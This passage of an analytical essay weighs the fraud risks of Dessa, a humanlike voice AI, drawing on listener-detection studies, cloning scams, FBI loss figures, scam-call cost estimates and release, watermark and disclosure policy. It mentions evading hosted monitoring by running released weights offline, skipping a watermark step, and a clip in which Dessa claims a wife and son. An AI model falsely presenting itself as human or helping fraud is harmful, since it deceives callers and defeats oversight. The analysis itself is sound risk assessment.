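Before Dessa appeared, listeners already could not reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one after hearing a single sentence. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people in Britain to judge 120 voices, each reading one sentence. Forty voices belonged to real people, 40 were clones of those people's voices, and 40 were generic voices from a commercial program. Listeners judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human. Each clone required only about four minutes of recordings. The team collected these judgements in October 2024, so generic voices have probably improved since.

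In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested listeners on the openings of scam calls. The 16 clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds and covered four frauds, such as a fake call from a bank. A person and a generic synthetic voice each delivered every script twice, once calmly and once urgently. The 22 listeners correctly identified the voice as human or synthetic in only 37.5% of the clips. Because the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong, a score below 50% does not necessarily mean the listeners did worse than guessing.

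Listeners most often answered "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Many took pauses and "um" as signs of a person, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions. The nine listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes did only slightly better than the whole group, missing an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips compared with 10. The study is small and used only two synthetic voices, but it suggests that hesitations like Dessa's would reassure people.

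Conversation was a harder test for machines, at least until recently. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 28 people talking to nine voice systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. By September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgements of these recordings, of real human conversations and of some wholly synthetic ones. They judged the voice systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and the real speakers of English 87% of the time.

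The systems did well on logic and on remembering what had just happened, but their mechanical rhythm, lack of hesitation and weak emotional expression showed that they were machines. Dessa seems to have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so it would probably score well above 31% in a half-minute recording. Li and colleagues also left out many human conversations with interruptions because many of the systems could not imitate them, though Dessa apparently can. Croucher's claim that something has changed is therefore more plausible for conversation than for short recorded messages, but nobody has published a similar test of Dessa.

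People in these experiments know that some of the voices are artificial, while someone answering the phone usually has no such warning. However, unlike someone listening to a recording, a person on the phone can ask the caller an awkward question.

Suspicion has drawbacks too. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people, covering 138 systems that generate or convert voices. Listeners were about as good at spotting fakes as they had been in 2021, but their accuracy on real recordings had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, which means they rejected more than a third of the genuine voices. Croucher's advice to "never trust, always verify" is sensible when a caller wants money, but a person who applied it to every call might hang up on a genuine call from a hospital.

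### Copying a person and sounding like a person

Several of Croucher's examples depended on copying a particular person, which is a different ability from the one in Block's clips. In 2025 an impostor used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice, which a consultant said had cost $150 to make.

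*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a fraud that relied on a familiar voice. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion told Arshad that such a voice lowers people's defences. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time.

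Dessa sounds like a person in the published clips, but no clip shows it copying someone the listener could name. It might be able to if a user could put a sample of somebody else's voice into its sound stream, as PersonaPlex allows. Block has not said whether Dessa can copy a voice this way or whether the company would prevent it.

The two abilities call for different defences. Croucher recommends the FBI's suggestion that families agree on a secret word to ask for, which works well against a clone of a daughter's voice. It is useless against a friendly stranger who claims to work for the bank, because customers rarely have a secret word with their bank. The best defence against that kind of call is to hang up and ring the number on the back of the card, which works equally well whether the caller is human or synthetic.

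He is less persuaded by the FBI's other tip, to listen for odd tone and word choice, because models like Dessa "are built to pass that test". He is probably right about tone, but Dessa's word choice is more likely to give it away, since it has called people Ronald by mistake.

### What the FBI's figures cover

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI. Those complaints reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported across all complaints.

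| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million |

The AI total covers far more than voice fraud, including chatbot-written emails, fake dating profiles and videos of celebrities recommending investments. The FBI gives no total for voice fraud alone. The closest figure is for "distress" scams, in which criminals imitate a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these scams, less than 1% of the AI total.

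The real figure is probably higher because, as the FBI points out about investment fraud, victims do not always know that AI was involved. But some complainants may wrongly blame AI for a call made by a person.

The larger numbers in the table matter more for Dessa because they come from frauds that need only a plausible stranger. Fake support agents and fake officials took a combined $2.9 billion. People aged 60 and over lost nearly half of the money that went to fake support, which fits Croucher's worry about elderly callers. A voice that copies nobody could therefore help with far bigger frauds than the fake kidnapping. But few of these complaints mention AI, which suggests that criminals already succeed without it.

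### The cost of a scammer's time

Croucher next draws on a 2012 paper in which Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why email scammers told such absurd stories about Nigerian princes. Herley answered that scammers have to spend time on every reply. Many people who respond to a plausible story become suspicious later and never pay, and an absurd story puts them off at the start. If a machine handles the replies, the scammer can use a plausible story and target a much larger audience.

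Some invented prices show how this works for telephone calls. Suppose a human caller earns $3 an hour and each call lasts 20 minutes, so a call costs $1. If a successful call brings in $1,000, the scammer covers the caller's wages when one call in 1,000 succeeds. Suppose instead that a $3,500 laptop runs a voice model day and night, one conversation at a time. It can make 72 calls a day, or about 26,000 in a year. Even if the laptop lasts only a year, each call costs about 13 cents, and one success in 7,500 calls covers the cost.

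This supports Croucher's conclusion that "everyone is a target" in the sense that almost everyone becomes worth calling, but not in the sense that everyone is likely to pay. The calculation also leaves out the costs of telephone lines and of collecting stolen money without getting caught, which a better voice does little to reduce. Human labour can also cost criminals very little. According to the FBI, gangs in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams by forcing trafficked people to work.

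Most of the saving for fraudsters would come from automation, which does not depend on Dessa. The FBI reports that investment scammers already use AI to produce thousands of conversations, each different enough to seem personal. Dessa might keep some people talking longer, but at present it seems poorly suited to fraud. A caller claiming to be from a bank would be unlikely to succeed after getting the customer's name wrong and asking again for a security code the customer had already given.

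A criminal would also want to control what the voice says. A cascade or a model like PersonaPlex accepts written instructions, but Block describes no such control for Dessa. A fraudster could still use Dessa for the friendly opening and have a person take over when money came up. That would save the human caller some time, and it would depend on the skills Dessa shows in the clips.

### Block's safety argument

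Block does not appear to have answered Croucher directly, but it has argued on safety grounds for the opposite conclusion, saying that a voice AI that cannot hear distress is itself dangerous.

There is now good evidence for the premise. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* describes a June 2026 experiment in which Martijn Bartelds, Federico Bianchi and James Zou tested four leading voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In three situations where the caller's tone conflicted with their words, all four systems acted on the words. They ended calls with people who were crying but insisted that nothing was wrong, approved bank transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices, and enrolled people whose agreement was plainly sarcastic.

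The frightened callers are especially relevant because fear in a customer's voice may mean that a criminal is on another line telling them what to say. A bank's voice system that detected the fear could prevent some fraud by delaying the transfer and asking a member of staff to call the customer back. The same ability could also help a fraudster's system detect when a victim was becoming suspicious.

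The main weakness of this argument as a defence of Dessa is that a model can recognise emotion without sounding human. A bank could use a model that recognises panic and answers in a calm, obviously synthetic voice. Block trained both abilities together on the same recordings, so it may not be easy to teach one without the other. But it could add a simple audio effect to the output, as film-makers do for robots, and the model would still recognise emotion. The voice would lose much of its charm, which is presumably why Block hasn't done this.

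Block's other answer is to let a few safety researchers examine the model early. Block doesn't name them on its page or explain whether they may publish what they find, and as of early December none appears to have published anything about Dessa. Block wants them to find unanticipated risks, but it doesn't mention fraud, a foreseeable one, in the announcement.

### Withholding a model and running it on a laptop

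The original Dessa startup was more explicit about the danger in 2019. That May, its researchers said they could type any phrase and have a synthetic Joe Rogan speak it (Axios, 2019). The demonstration was lighthearted and included tongue-twisters and the question of whether chimpanzees could beat humans at hockey. According to HotHardware's *Dessa Clones Joe Rogan's Voice With AI*, Dessa said the system, called RealTalk, could copy anyone's voice given enough data.

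The startup also published a list of possible abuses. Futurism's *Faux Rogan* mentions two of them, impersonating an official to enter a secure building and impersonating a politician to influence an election. Dessa said it would not release the research, the model or the data because of these dangers. RealTalk could copy a known person's voice but could not hold a conversation, whereas the new Dessa, in its published clips, holds conversations without copying a known person.

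Withholding RealTalk did not keep voice cloning from the public for long. By 2024, Lavan and colleagues could clone the voices of 40 people with a commercial service. The decision may still have been right, since it avoided adding to the problem while banks and telephone companies had little experience with it. A similar decision about Dessa would matter more, because the model runs on a laptop.

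When a company runs a voice model on its own servers, every conversation passes through its equipment. OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models. It would miss some abuse, but if one account started making thousands of calls about unpaid taxes, OpenAI could notice and close the account.

If Block released Dessa's weights, a fraudster could download them and run Dessa on a laptop with no connection to Block. Block would have no record of the calls and no way to stop them. It could fix a fault in the next version, but people could keep using the old one. Block could keep some control by instead releasing an app that checks in with its servers and won't start for banned users, unless someone removed the check. The privacy of running Dessa offline would also benefit other users, who could discuss a divorce with Dessa without sending the conversation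 to a company.

A watermark would help only partly. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has put SynthID, a hidden signal that software can detect, into supported GPT-Live audio, and it offers a public tool for checking files. The tool is useful to a journalist who has received a suspicious recording, but does much less for someone in the middle of a phone call, who has no file to check. If Block added a watermark as a separate step after Dessa produced the sound, a user with the whole program could skip that step.

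### Disclosure rules

VoxRater, a site that tests voice products, describes two relevant rules. In February 2024, the month after the imitation of Biden, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices in automated calls count as artificial, which makes such calls illegal without the recipient's prior consent. The ruling concerns consent more than disclosure. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, enforceable from 2 August 2026 according to VoxRater, requires a voice agent to tell people that it is not human.

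Criminals will ignore both rules, so the rules will mainly affect honest businesses. A European shop that used Dessa to answer its phone would need the voice to identify itself as an AI. That could be awkward because, in one of its maker's clips, Dessa claims to have a wife and a newborn son.
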